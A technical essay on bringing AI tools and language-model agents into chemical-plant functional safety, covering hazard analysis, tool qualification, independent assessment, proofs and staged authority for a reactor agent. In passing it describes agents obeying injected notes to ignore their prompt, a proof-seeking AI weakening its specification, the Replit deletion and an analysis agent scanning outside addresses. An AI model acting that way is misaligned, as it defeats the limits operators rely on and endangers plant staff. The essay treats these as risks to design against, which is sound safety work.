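Studies of two other methods also find that language models are better at drafting safety analyses than at making the judgements in them. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) examines the ways each component can fail. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review, finds that language models speed up the writing and suggest new failure modes, but estimate severity, occurrence and detection inconsistently. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) identifies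 control actions that would be unsafe in some circumstances, such as opening a vent too late. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to apply STPA to automatic emergency braking and electricity demand management, and concluded that ChatGPT might be inadequate without human intervention. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) found weaknesses in stand-alone analyses by ChatGPT and Gemini.

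Better software around the model can make its output more consistent. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes a tool that writes hazard scenarios based on NASA's collection of aviation safety reports. When a separate method set the main facts of each scenario before the model wrote the narrative, the standard deviation of the realism scores fell from 0.12 to 0.02. However, a set of consistently realistic scenarios can still omit an important hazard.

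### What an expert list cannot show

Suppose a plant has 50 hazards and experts list 40 of them. An AI system also lists 40 items: 32 that match the experts' list, 4 real hazards the experts missed, and 4 that are not hazards. If the experts' list is used to check the AI's, 8 items will be counted as false, although only 4 are. The check also can't reveal the 6 hazards on neither list, which are the most dangerous because nobody has protected against them.

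Experts also disagree. Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that five experienced engineers would draw five different fault trees for the same system, and that the right severity rating depends on where people use it. In Wu and colleagues' project, pairs of engineers agreed on only about 90% of the annotations they reviewed, even after training on shared definitions. A competent engineer would therefore probably not get a perfect score on that test either.

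A company can also use its own unpublished incidents to test an AI tool. It gives the tool the design documents from before an incident and checks whether the resulting analysis includes what later went wrong. The incident must be unpublished because the model's training data probably includes accounts of well-known accidents such as Flixborough. This is a check on the tool, but most sites have too few suitable incidents to measure its miss rate.

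### Whether the team or the AI should go first

A team that starts from an AI draft may find fewer hazards on its own. Siddique calls this effect the "competence shadow" and gives four causes. The draft's categories shape what the team looks for, and checking the draft takes time the team could have spent searching. Engineers also doubt hazards that the AI didn't mention, and managers shorten the schedule because the draft took only minutes to produce.

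For example, suppose a team working alone finds 32 of 40 hazards, and an AI draft contains 28 of them and omits 12. A team that reads the draft first has to find more than 4 of those 12 to do better than it would alone. If it finds only 3, the final list has 31 hazards, one fewer than the team would have found without the AI. If the draft did not affect the team's search, the team would find about 80% of the 12, for a total of nearly 38.

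Siddique's argument is theoretical. Siddique's own estimate is that engineers spend 60% to 70% of their effort verifying a draft, and nobody has measured the full effect on HAZOP teams. But the remedy is easy to apply. The team does its own analysis first and then asks the AI what is missing. This keeps most of the benefit, although the team loses the time a ready-made draft would save.

AI can also look for contradictions, which requires less judgement. Myklebust and colleagues suggest having an assistant compare a new analysis with past ones and identify conflicting assumptions. For example, it might find that the operator has three minutes to open a valve in the HAZOP but five in a change request.

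Conventional programs can do some of this checking too. In *ChemE-as-Code* (Schweidtmann, 2026), agents developed a preliminary design for an ammonia plant, including a HAZOP, for $224 in model fees. Automated checks tested the design against rules, such as that every instrument on a drawing must also be in the instrument list. When Schweidtmann planted faults, the checks found those their rules covered and missed the rest. No independent engineer has reviewed the design, and Schweidtmann says a HAZOP still needs a team.

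### Tool classes and confidence levels

For software, the safety standards already have rules about how far developers may trust their tools. IEC (2010) sets requirements for design tools, translators and testing tools in the current edition of IEC 61508's software part. The standard divides off-line tools, which engineers use during development, into three classes:

| Class | Effect an error in the tool can have | Conventional example | AI example |
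|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | None on the executable code | Text editor | An assistant that formats meeting notes |
| T2 | It can hide a fault but not create one | Test coverage tool | A test writer, or a reviewer that only comments |
| T3 | It can put a fault into the code | Compiler | A code generator |

An AI reviewer that also corrects the code moves from tool class T2 to T3. Developers need evidence that a T3 tool works as documented, either from validation or from a record of successful use. Without it, they need measures to control the faults the tool might introduce. Such evidence is hard to get for a language model, because it can be given almost any request and changes with every version.

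The tool classes are a poor guide to the risk of using AI to draft hazard analyses. The standard gives a requirements tool that doesn't generate code as an example of T1, the least strict class. Yet a hazard missing from the requirements can be worse than a coding error, because developers who follow the requirements will build a system without protection against it.

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, bases its tool confidence levels (TCL) on two questions:

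| Could a tool error cause or hide a fault? | Confidence that someone or something would prevent or catch it | Level |
|---|---|---|
| No | Not relevant | TCL1 |
| Yes | High | TCL1 |
| Yes | Medium | TCL2 |
| Yes | Low | TCL3 |

Tools at tool confidence level 1 (TCL1) need no qualification, but tools at TCL2 and TCL3 do. AI code generators, test writers and reviewers could all cause or hide a fault, so their level depends on what happens to their output. A code generator may be at TCL1 if engineers review every generated function and test it independently, but it is at TCL3 if its code goes straight into the car. An AI reviewer can be at TCL1 when it supplements a thorough human review, but not when it replaces one.

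The report adopted by the Bureau of Indian Standards is formally stricter, because it has no known method for a class III model that helps develop a safety function (level B1). But engineers can verify a code generator's output as they would any other software, so the lack of a known method is a weak reason to ban the generator.

The draft third edition of IEC 61508 gives more space to off-line tools, with a mandatory annex on confidence in them that includes classifying each tool in the context of its use. It also distinguishes direct verification of a tool's output, which depends on no other software tool, from indirect verification, which does. An engineer who reads AI-generated code verifies it directly, while a check by a second AI is only indirect verification.

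### When the checker makes the same mistake

Suppose an AI generator puts a dangerous fault into 2% of the functions it writes. A check that catches 90% of these faults leaves one function in 500 faulty. Suppose instead that the checker uses the same model as the generator, and 30% of the faults come from misunderstandings they share. If the checker catches none of those and 90% of the rest, it catches 63% overall and leaves about one function in 135 faulty.

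A shared misunderstanding might start with a gap in the specification. For example, the specification might require a trip when two of three transmitters read above 10 bar, but not say what should happen if a transmitter fails. The generator might then write a program that ignores the failed transmitter and trips only when both of the others read above 10 bar. If one of those is also stuck at a low reading, the trip will never act. A test writer built on the same model may fill the gap in the same way and write a test that expects this behaviour, so the code passes.

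Wu and colleagues used a Qwen model to grade the output of other models, including two from the Qwen family. To check for favouritism, they had GPT-5.5 grade the same Qwen outputs. The two graders agreed with human experts almost equally well, which is some reassurance that the Qwen grader did not favour its own family. But both graders were given the experts' answers. A code reviewer has no such answer to consult, so the result is only weak evidence about whether two copies of a model overlook the same fault.

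Using a different model should reduce the overlap, but models trained on similar text may still share assumptions. A person who works from the hazard analysis, without seeing the AI's code first, is a better source of test cases for the few functions that matter most.

Siddique objects that tool qualification addresses whether a tool works correctly and ignores how it affects the people using it. An engineer who checks generated code all day may catch far fewer faults than assumed in the TCL1 argument, so the company needs to measure what share of faults its engineers catch.

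### Who may assess the work

A functional safety assessment examines whether the developers have followed the safety lifecycle and whether the results justify the claimed SIL. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 sets minimum levels of independence for whoever assesses the design and construction of a safety-related system:

| SIL | Minimum independence | If the design is new or complex |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Another person | Another person |
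| 2 | Another person | Another department |
| 3 | Another department | Another organisation |
| 4 | Another organisation | Another organisation |

According to Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026), the standard expects several assessments over the lifecycle, and using more independent assessors at higher safety integrity levels (SILs) protects against self-confirmation bias. Intertek sells such assessments, but the bias is real, since people who have spent a year on a design tend to see what they meant to build. Novelty calls for more independence at SIL 2 and 3, so a company developing safety software with AI for the first time should probably plan for the greater degree of independence listed for its SIL.

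IEC's draft of the third edition adds a mandatory annex with separate minimum levels of independence for verification, for validation, and for audit and assessment. IEC's list of changes in the final version includes more detailed requirements on the competence of people.

An AI system can't meet these requirements by itself, because it is not a person, a department or an organisation. It could have some of the qualities the rules are meant to secure, since a model that had no part in the design is not subject to pressure from deadlines or managers. But someone chooses the model, writes its instructions and decides what information it gets. If that person belongs to the development team, the assessment is no more independent than the team. An independent assessor could use the AI as a tool, for example to trace 2,000 requirements to their tests, while remaining responsible for the judgement.

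Organisational independence between the developer and the assessor is not enough if both use the same AI model, because one misreading of the standard can then affect both the design and its assessment. Each should tell the other which models it used, and the assessor should do at least the critical checks without the developer's model.

### Accepting code because of a proof

For some properties, developers can avoid trusting the AI by requiring a machine-checked proof. An engineer writes the specification in a formal language, and the AI writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification. A small conventional program, the proof checker, then verifies every step and rejects the proof if any step is wrong. This works for ordinary code written by a neural network, but proving properties of the network itself would be much harder.

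For the trip with three transmitters a, b and c, the specification might be:

trip if and only if at least two of a, b and c are above 10 bar

A proof covers every possible input, which testing often can't. Three transmitters with 4,096 possible readings each can produce about 69 billion combinations, which a computer running a million tests a second would finish in 19 hours. But if the program also uses the previous set of readings, the number of combinations is squared, and the same computer would need about 150 million years.

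If the engineer had written "if" instead of "if and only if" in the specification, a program that always trips would satisfy it. An AI trying to get a proof accepted may well find such a shortcut. It might also change the specification or add a convenient assumption, so engineers need to lock the specification and review every assumption in the proof.

The safety argument then relies on other parts of the system instead. The proof checker becomes a T2 tool, because a bug in it could hide a fault. The compiler that turns the proved code into machine instructions is still T3, unless that step is also proved. The proof also assumes that the processor works and that the transmitters measure the real pressure.

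Above all, the proof establishes only that the program meets the specification. If the engineer specifies a trip at 26 bar when the vessel needs one at 2.6, the AI can prove that the program trips at 26. The specification in the example also still omits what to do if a transmitter fails, and a proof cannot supply the missing requirement. In HSE's analysis of control-system incidents, the specification was the primary cause about three times as often as design and implementation, where proofs mainly help. Engineers who no longer have to read every line of generated code can spend that time going through the specification with the people who run the plant.

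## Writing the specification of an AI agent's role

An agent's role needs a specification as much as a trip does. A role specification states an AI system's tasks, permissions, limits, human decision points, fallback and conditions for review. It sets bounds on behaviour that nobody can fully describe in advance, rather than giving the right answer for every situation. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for ONR, points out that if engineers could write down the correct decision for every input, conventional software would probably be a better way to implement those decisions.

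### The procedure in order

1. Divide the process into tasks, each with one output that somebody or something uses. "Supports the operators" is too broad to assess, but "recommends a pressure set point" is not. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, observe of medical agents that dividing work by task, and not by field of expertise, makes rules easier to enforce because decisions then follow a predictable path.
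2. Ask what harm a wrong, late or missing output could cause. People tend to forget the missing ones, and Adelard notes that an omission can be much harder to spot than an incorrect statement.
3. Find the safety functions and change procedures that each task touches. Include indirect effects, such as a maintenance schedule that postpones the test of a relief valve.
4. Choose the least authority that achieves the purpose. If the purpose is to save an operator half an hour of reading, the agent needs no permission to write to anything.
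5. Set the limits, the points at which a person decides, and the fallback, which is what the plant does when the agent is wrong, silent or switched off.
6. State the evidence that the company requires before the agent starts.
7. Name an owner who has the authority to stop the agent, and list the events that reopen the decision, such as a new model version, a new feedstock or a cut in staffing.

The order matters most for steps 3 and 4. A team that starts from what the product can do will usually give the agent authority to do all of it, then look for safeguards to justify that decision.

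For step 6, the team has to know which claim it is trying to prove. Adelard distinguishes three. The first is that the plant can tolerate any failure of the AI. Engineers support it by showing that every possible output is safe, which takes hardly any knowledge of the model. The second is that other components prevent the AI's failures from causing harm, so engineers test those components. The third is that the AI leaves some risk but prevents a larger one. Supporting this claim requires comparing accidents with and without the AI, and nobody can collect enough data on rare accidents.

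The first claim is therefore attractive, but it has two problems. First, engineers have to check combinations of outputs as well as single ones. If the agent may set the pressure anywhere up to 9 bar and the feed anywhere up to 110% of normal, the two maximums together may be unsafe although each is safe alone. Second, as Adelard remarks, a random number generator confined to a safe range would also be tolerable. British safety law requires companies to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, so the company also has to show that the agent does better than a conventional alternative.

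### Finding unsafe actions with STPA

In step 2, people usually stop after thinking of one wrong output. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a more thorough way to search. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) explains that engineers who use STPA treat an accident as a loss of control and not only as the breakdown of a part. They first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Then they draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to what and which measurements come back. Next they look for ways each command could be unsafe, and finally they work out how each could come about.

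The STPA Handbook, by Nancy Leveson and John Thomas, lists four types of unsafe action. For example, an agent may be able to lower a reactor's pressure set point. When it does, the control loop opens a vent, and a scrubber cleans the escaping gas. A conventional supervisor takes control from the agent at 9.2 bar, and the trip acts at 10 bar.

| Type of unsafe action | Example | What the specification needs |
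|---|---|---|
| The agent does not act when it should | The cooling weakens and the agent leaves the set point at 9 bar | An alarm and a fallback that work without the agent |
| It acts when acting is unsafe | It lowers the set point while the scrubber is out of service, and untreated gas escapes | The controller refuses the change while the scrubber is off |
| It acts too early, too late or in the wrong order | It lowers the set point ten minutes after the cooling weakens | The supervisor takes over at 9.2 bar, whatever the agent is doing |
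| It stops too soon or continues too long | It lowers the set point, then raises it again while the cooling is still weak | The controller refuses any increase until the cooling flow has been normal for 30 minutes |

A permission or a range limit can stop an agent from acting but cannot make it act, so it does nothing about a needed action that the agent never takes and little about one that comes too late. If the plant needs the pressure to come down when the cooling weakens, something other than the agent has to make sure that it does.

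The last step, looking for causes, often leads to parts of the plant outside the model. The agent may leave the set point at 9 bar because its reading of the cooling flow is an hour old, or because a fitter's note describes the pump as under test. The agent may also be working as intended. Barrett and colleagues stress that a system can become hazardous even when every AI in it operates exactly as its developers trained it. For example, the agent may raise the pressure for a good reason at the same moment that an operator raises the feed for another.

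STPA doesn't estimate how often any of this will happen, so it complements but doesn't replace a layer of protection analysis. Barrett and colleagues developed their AI version of STPA for one simple arrangement of controller and process, and left systems with several agents to later work.

### Seven tasks at the reactor

The reactor from the protection-layer example has a relief valve, a trip that may fail at most one time in twenty, and an operator who responds to a pressure alarm. The normal set point is 8.5 bar. Suppose the company has proposed seven tasks for a language-model agent there.

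| Task | Authority | Reason | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising the shift log | Inform | The summary could omit a fault that develops slowly | Each statement links to its log entry, and the next operator still reads every entry about alarms, the trip and the relief valve |
| Ranking alarms | Advise, on a second screen | If the agent hid the pressure alarm, the plant would lose its credit for the operator's response | The agent cannot hide, delay or re-rank the pressure alarm |
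| Recommending a set point | Recommend | A bad set point brings the reactor closer to a trip | The operator enters the value and can see both pressure transmitters |
| Moving the set point within limits | Bounded control, but only after a period of recommending | Engineers can check the whole permitted range in advance | The controller enforces a range of 8 to 9 bar, and the supervisor takes over at 9.2 |
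| Drafting a change request | Draft | Nothing changes until people have reviewed the draft | A named engineer adopts the request, and someone who operates the reactor helps assess it |
| Approving a trip bypass | None | A wrong approval removes the main protection | A shift manager approves; the agent may check the form and count the hours |
| Altering a trip setting | None | One wrong value can disable the trip without anyone noticing | The agent has no write access and no network route to the trip; it may draft a request |

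The plant must also meet its risk target without any credit for the agent. This applies to all seven tasks, because the model is probably in technology class III, which has no accepted method of assurance.

Ranking alarms and moving the set point are each acceptable alone, but together they recreate the problem in the earlier example, in which one misreading both raised the pressure and hid the alarm. The condition on the pressure alarm prevents this. If the company could not enforce that condition, for example because the supplier's software ranks all alarms or none, it could not give the agent both tasks. The team therefore has to check the rows of the table in pairs after deciding each one.

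Engineers temporarily switch off, or bypass, a trip to test or repair its transmitter without stopping the reactor. On the original figures, while the trip is off, the reactor would burst twenty times as often as the company tolerates. Eighteen days of bypass would therefore use up the tolerable risk for a whole year. About 110 four-hour bypasses would do the same, even though each adds little risk. An agent is well suited to tracking the total hours, and a conventional program can refuse further requests once the total reaches the limit.

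In ordinary cases, the agent might judge the requests better than a tired shift manager, but the manager may know something that is not in any system, such as that the only experienced operator has just gone home ill. The agent would also save the manager only about 17 hours a year if the site has two requests a week and each takes ten minutes. Under the least-authority rule, that is a poor reason to let a model switch off the main protection.

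An AI agent gets more latitude to draft a change request than to approve a bypass, even though the change may be far more dangerous. An approval takes effect immediately, whereas errors in a draft can be caught by an engineer, in an assessment or at authorisation before the change reaches the reactor.

### Wording a requirement so that a test can fail it

"A human stays in the loop" is a common sentence in role specifications, but no test can show that a system violates it, because it doesn't specify who the human is, what they can see, how long they have to respond or what happens if they don't. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA (2026), told a conference of aviation authorities that placing a person in the loop is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations as well as normal ones.

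For the trip bypass, the specification could contain this instead:

- A bypass of the pressure trip starts only when a shift manager on the authorised list approves it from their own account. The manager must not be the person who requested it, and must first enter the reading of the local pressure gauge and name the operator who will watch it.
- The bypass ends by itself after four hours.
- If nobody approves the request within 30 minutes, it lapses and the trip stays in service.

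An engineer can test the software by trying to approve a bypass from the agent's account, the requester's account and the account of a manager who is not on the list. All three attempts must fail. The engineer can also check what happens when a request goes unanswered and when an approved bypass reaches its time limit. To test the manager's judgement, the company can run drills in which some requests contain a good reason to refuse, such as a relief valve that is away for repair.

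For moving the set point, the requirement could read:

- The controller accepts a set point from the agent only if it is between 8.0 and 9.0 bar, differs from the current one by no more than 0.1 bar, and arrives at least ten minutes after the last change.
- If the controller receives no valid message from the agent for five minutes, it holds the current set point and alerts the operator.

A request to go from 8.9 to 9.0 bar must succeed, and a request to go from 9.0 to 9.1 bar must fail. A request for a 0.2 bar step must also fail, as must a request for a second change five minutes after the first. The engineer then unplugs the agent and checks that the alert sounds. Going from 8.5 to 9.0 bar takes five steps and therefore at least 40 minutes, which gives an operator time to notice.

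The second requirement's fallback, holding the current set point if the agent stops communicating, came from the STPA table. If the set point instead returned to the normal 8.5 bar after the agent had lowered it to 8.2 because of weak cooling, the controller would raise the pressure at the wrong time. If it returned to 8.5 from 8.8 while the scrubber was off, the controller would open the vent. Holding the current value avoids both problems, and engineers have already checked that every value in the range is safe.

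Neither requirement determines which set point the agent should choose, so the company also needs a measure of how well the agent does its job, such as steam used per tonne of product compared with the conventional controller. That measure can be a rate or an average, but a limit that protects people should have a definite pass or fail criterion.

### Limits that a prompt cannot enforce

Developers can easily state nearly any of these limits in the agent's prompt, but the agent may not follow them, as the Replit deletion showed. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) note in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that a prompt only makes a forbidden action less likely, while an access permission prevents it.

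A simple way to sort the limits is to suppose that the agent reads a contractor's note telling it to ignore its prompt, and obeys. Any limit that must still hold after that must be enforced outside the prompt. At the reactor, the prompt can hold preferences, such as putting the relief valve first in the log summary or favouring set points that save steam. Account permissions determine which systems the agent can read and which it can write to. The controller enforces the range, the step size and the waiting time. The trip, which has its own transmitter, enforces the limit whose breach could burst the vessel.

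Checks inside the agent's own software are weaker than they look. Kaptein and colleagues note that an agent able to write and run code could, in principle, write code that bypasses the checks. The company also can't audit or update them separately from the agent.

Permissions have a weakness too, because they usually ignore what the agent has already done. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that may read a database and may send email. Each permission is harmless alone, but the agent can use the two in succession to send confidential data out of the company. They propose a separate program that judges each action against the whole sequence so far. Two of the three authors work for a vendor, Kyvvu, and the paper reports no experiments, but the point about sequences is correct. At the reactor, the rule that forbids an increase until the cooling has been normal for 30 minutes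 also depends on earlier events. A conventional supervisor with a timer can enforce this rule, which a fixed permission cannot express.

Human approval of each action does not by itself guard against harmful sequences of actions, because the operator sees only the proposed action, and the problem may lie in the earlier ones. If the company wants the operator to catch a gradual rise in a set point, the screen has to show the set point's history as well as the proposed change.

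### Scales for stating authority

The seven-task table uses plain words such as "recommend" and "draft". Regulators have published scales that could replace them. EASA's is the most detailed. EASA set it out in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024:

| Level | What the AI does | Authority of the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps the user take in or analyse information | Full |
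| 1B | Helps the user decide | Full |
| 2A | Acts automatically; the user can check every decision and intervene in every action | Full |
| 2B | Makes some decisions and acts on them; the user can intervene in every action | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts; the user can override it for safety, after an alert | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no user involved | Not applicable |

The guidance in Issue 02 stops at level 2B. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a Proposed Issue 03 that extends it to level 3, where the user is remote or absent. Comments closed on 12 August, and the text is still a proposal. An unofficial summary, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes two forms of level 3 oversight in the new text, one by a remote person who steps in after an alert and the other by an independent system that replaces the human monitor. The formal rules are further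 behind, since the rule proposal of November 2025 prepares the industry for levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA's current roadmap also has a level 0, for AI that analyses information without dealing directly with a user or contributing to a decision.

Adelard's scale for nuclear sites has four levels. At "information" and "advice", the AI takes no action. At "limited control", it takes simple actions of limited scope, such as changing one parameter up to a fixed limit. At "full autonomy", it plans complex sequences that affect several systems. Adelard describes these levels as similar to those in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) strategic plan for AI, which run from insight through collaboration and operation to full autonomy. The NRC levels depend on whether a person or the machine makes the decision. Adelard's also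 depend on how much the machine can affect, which makes them more useful for a plant where the AI should be allowed to change one set point and nothing else.

The EASA and Adelard scales don't always classify functions the same way. Ranking alarms is level 1A on EASA's scale, because that level includes organising incoming information. On Adelard's, highlighting unusual values already counts as advice. If the agent prepares a new set point and the controller applies it after the operator approves it, this is level 2A for EASA because the action is automatic, but it fits Adelard's definition of advice well because the operator has to accept it. A company that writes only "level 2" in a contract may therefore not get what it expected.

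Under EASA's classification, moving the set point within limits could be 2A, 2B or 3A, depending on whether the operator can check every move, can intervene in every move, or steps in only after an alert. The software might be identical in all three cases. EASA advises applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt, and to grade a system by the highest level that any of its functions reaches. An agent that writes summaries all year and moves a set point once would be graded on moving the set point. EASA also warns against dividing a system into very small functions when grading it, because people were never meant to oversee some of them and the grade would be too high. The seven tasks at the reactor are listed separately for a different purpose, which is to decide permissions one at a time.

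These scales mainly leave out the harm that a bad change could cause. Under Adelard's definitions, changing the pressure set point and changing the trip setting are both limited control if done within a range, because each involves one parameter and a fixed limit. But the trip still protects against a bad set point, while a bad trip setting may leave only the relief valve as protection. EASA deals with this by treating a system's criticality separately from its level and using both to determine how much evidence an applicant needs.

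A level also omits most of what an engineer needs to build the system: the range, the speed of change, which component enforces the limit, and the fallback. It is useful as the heading of a row, but the rest of the row must supply these details. As a heading, it lets a manager see at a glance whether an agent advises or acts, and it gives a supplier and a regulator a common term.

### How teams arrive at requirements

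The procedure assumes that people can decide an agent's role before they build the agent, but most developers do not seem to work that way. Cannavale, Della Porta and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents*, interviewed 36 practitioners in Europe, Canada and the United States. Their teams usually start with a vague need, build a first version, watch what it does, revise the requirements and repeat the process. Over time, the requirements change from a list of functions to a set of tests and acceptable failure rates.

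Many of the new requirements come from failures. One participant's log-analysis agent took its role as an "analyst" too literally and began writing scripts that scanned outside internet addresses, which nobody had thought to forbid. The participant proposed thoroughly rewriting the prompt, although blocking the agent's outgoing connections would have been more reliable. In another project, the team reviewed failed cases and added a requirement that the agent avoid unfounded confidence, and the product manager delayed the release.

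The prompt often served as the requirements document. That is convenient, but in a plant it would mix preferences the agent is allowed to get wrong with limits it must never break. A supervisor who edited the prompt might then change both.

One participant's project did not follow the loop. The participant had a small, well-defined task, wrote a simple specification at the start and found that it was nearly right. This gives some support for dividing the work into narrow tasks.

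Cannavale and colleagues showed their theory to six of the participants, whose feedback was that compliance rules such as the EU AI Act are often decisive and can block a requirement or force a redesign before anyone has tested the agent's behaviour. The researchers expect their theory to fit less well in safety-critical fields, where rules require more specification at the start. Their only evidence was the interviews, and most of the participants worked for consultancies or on internal products, so the study shows how agent builders describe their work, not how a chemical plant would do it.

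The bypass task is an example of such a redirection. Before anyone writes a prompt, step 3 of the procedure rules out an agent that approves routine bypasses at the reactor, because the task involves the trip. The team therefore can't build the agent, watch it for a month and tighten the rules after each mistake, as a software team might elsewhere. It has to ask what the managers needed. If they were losing time on incomplete forms and had no running total of bypass hours, an agent that checks forms and counts hours meets the need with no authority over the trip.

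Learning from failures is still valuable as long as they do no harm. The team can run the loop on a simulator and on old logs, then add what it learns to the specification through the plant's change procedure. If nobody has revised the role specification after three months of trials, probably nobody has looked closely at the results.

### Fixing the role or widening it in stages

A company can fix the agent's role once, or start with a narrow role and widen it as evidence accumulates. A fixed role is easier to analyse and to explain to operators. It also removes the temptation to expand the agent's authority after every month without an incident. However, people must choose the role when they know least about the agent. A cautious choice deprives the plant of benefits for years, while people may not discover that they were too optimistic until the plant trips.

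There are precedents for widening an agent's role in stages. At Yokkaichi, operators entered the controller's recommendations by hand for six months before it moved any valves. Adelard recommends that the nuclear industry develop its methods on systems with at most limited control before it attempts full autonomy, and suggests that early adopters start with systems that have no safety role. According to mefby, EASA's proposed text allows for "shadow operations", in which a system runs in real conditions to gather data but has no authority.

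An agent's success at one stage is weak evidence that it will succeed at the next. While the agent only recommends actions, operators reject its worst recommendations, so the reactor never enters the states those would have led to. Once the agent moves the set point itself, its earlier moves affect the conditions it observes. In Alhazmi's simulations, two of the three trips followed a series of actions that each looked acceptable, so even a long record of good individual recommendations would not reveal this risk.

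So the company should decide the stages and the evidence for each one before the agent starts, when nobody has yet grown fond of it. To go from recommending a set point to moving it, the reactor's owner could require all of the following:

- Engineers have sent the controller every kind of forbidden command, frozen the agent and cut its connection, and the limits and fallback worked each time.
- The agent has made 1,500 recommendations in a row without one that an engineer, looking back, judges unsafe. This supports a rate below one in 500 at 95% confidence. At twelve recommendations a day it takes about four months. The count includes recommendations that operators refused.
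- The agent has run the simulated reactor by itself for long periods, including faults that develop over hours.
- Operators have taken over from the agent in drills, without warning, on every shift.
- The agent does better than the conventional controller on the measure that justified the project.

Only the first of these protects anyone if the others turn out to be misleading, so the company should not compromise on it in return for a good score on another. Even then, the company should start with a narrow range, perhaps 8.4 to 8.6 bar, and widen it after another few months.

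After the step, the company has to find out whether the agent is causing more demands on the trip. Demands are too rare for a count to show this soon, since the reactor is expected to lose control of its pressure only once in ten years. The company can instead count a more frequent event that comes before a demand, such as the pressure passing 9.2 bar. Suppose this used to happen six times a year. If the company reopens the decision whenever it happens ten or more times in a year, chance alone will trigger a needless review about one year in twelve. If the true rate has doubled, the company will detect the increase within a year about three times in four. A lower threshold would detect more real increases but trigger more needless reviews, which is a reasonable trade-off for a reactor.

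Reducing the agent's authority should require much less evidence than extending it. Any operator should be able to restrict the agent to making recommendations without calling anyone or proving anything. A new model version should also start with authority one stage lower until it has passed its tests. The owner then decides, in writing, whether to restore the earlier authority.

Some authority should stay outside the stages. A thousand good set points are not evidence about how the agent would handle trip bypasses, because choosing set points is a different task and the trip was in service throughout. A change to the plant could justify reopening that row. If the company fitted a second, independent trip that also fails no more than one time in twenty, the reactor would still meet its risk target while the first was bypassed, and a wrong approval would do far less damage. The company could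 then consider letting the agent approve routine bypasses, provided a conventional interlock prevented anyone from bypassing both trips at once.
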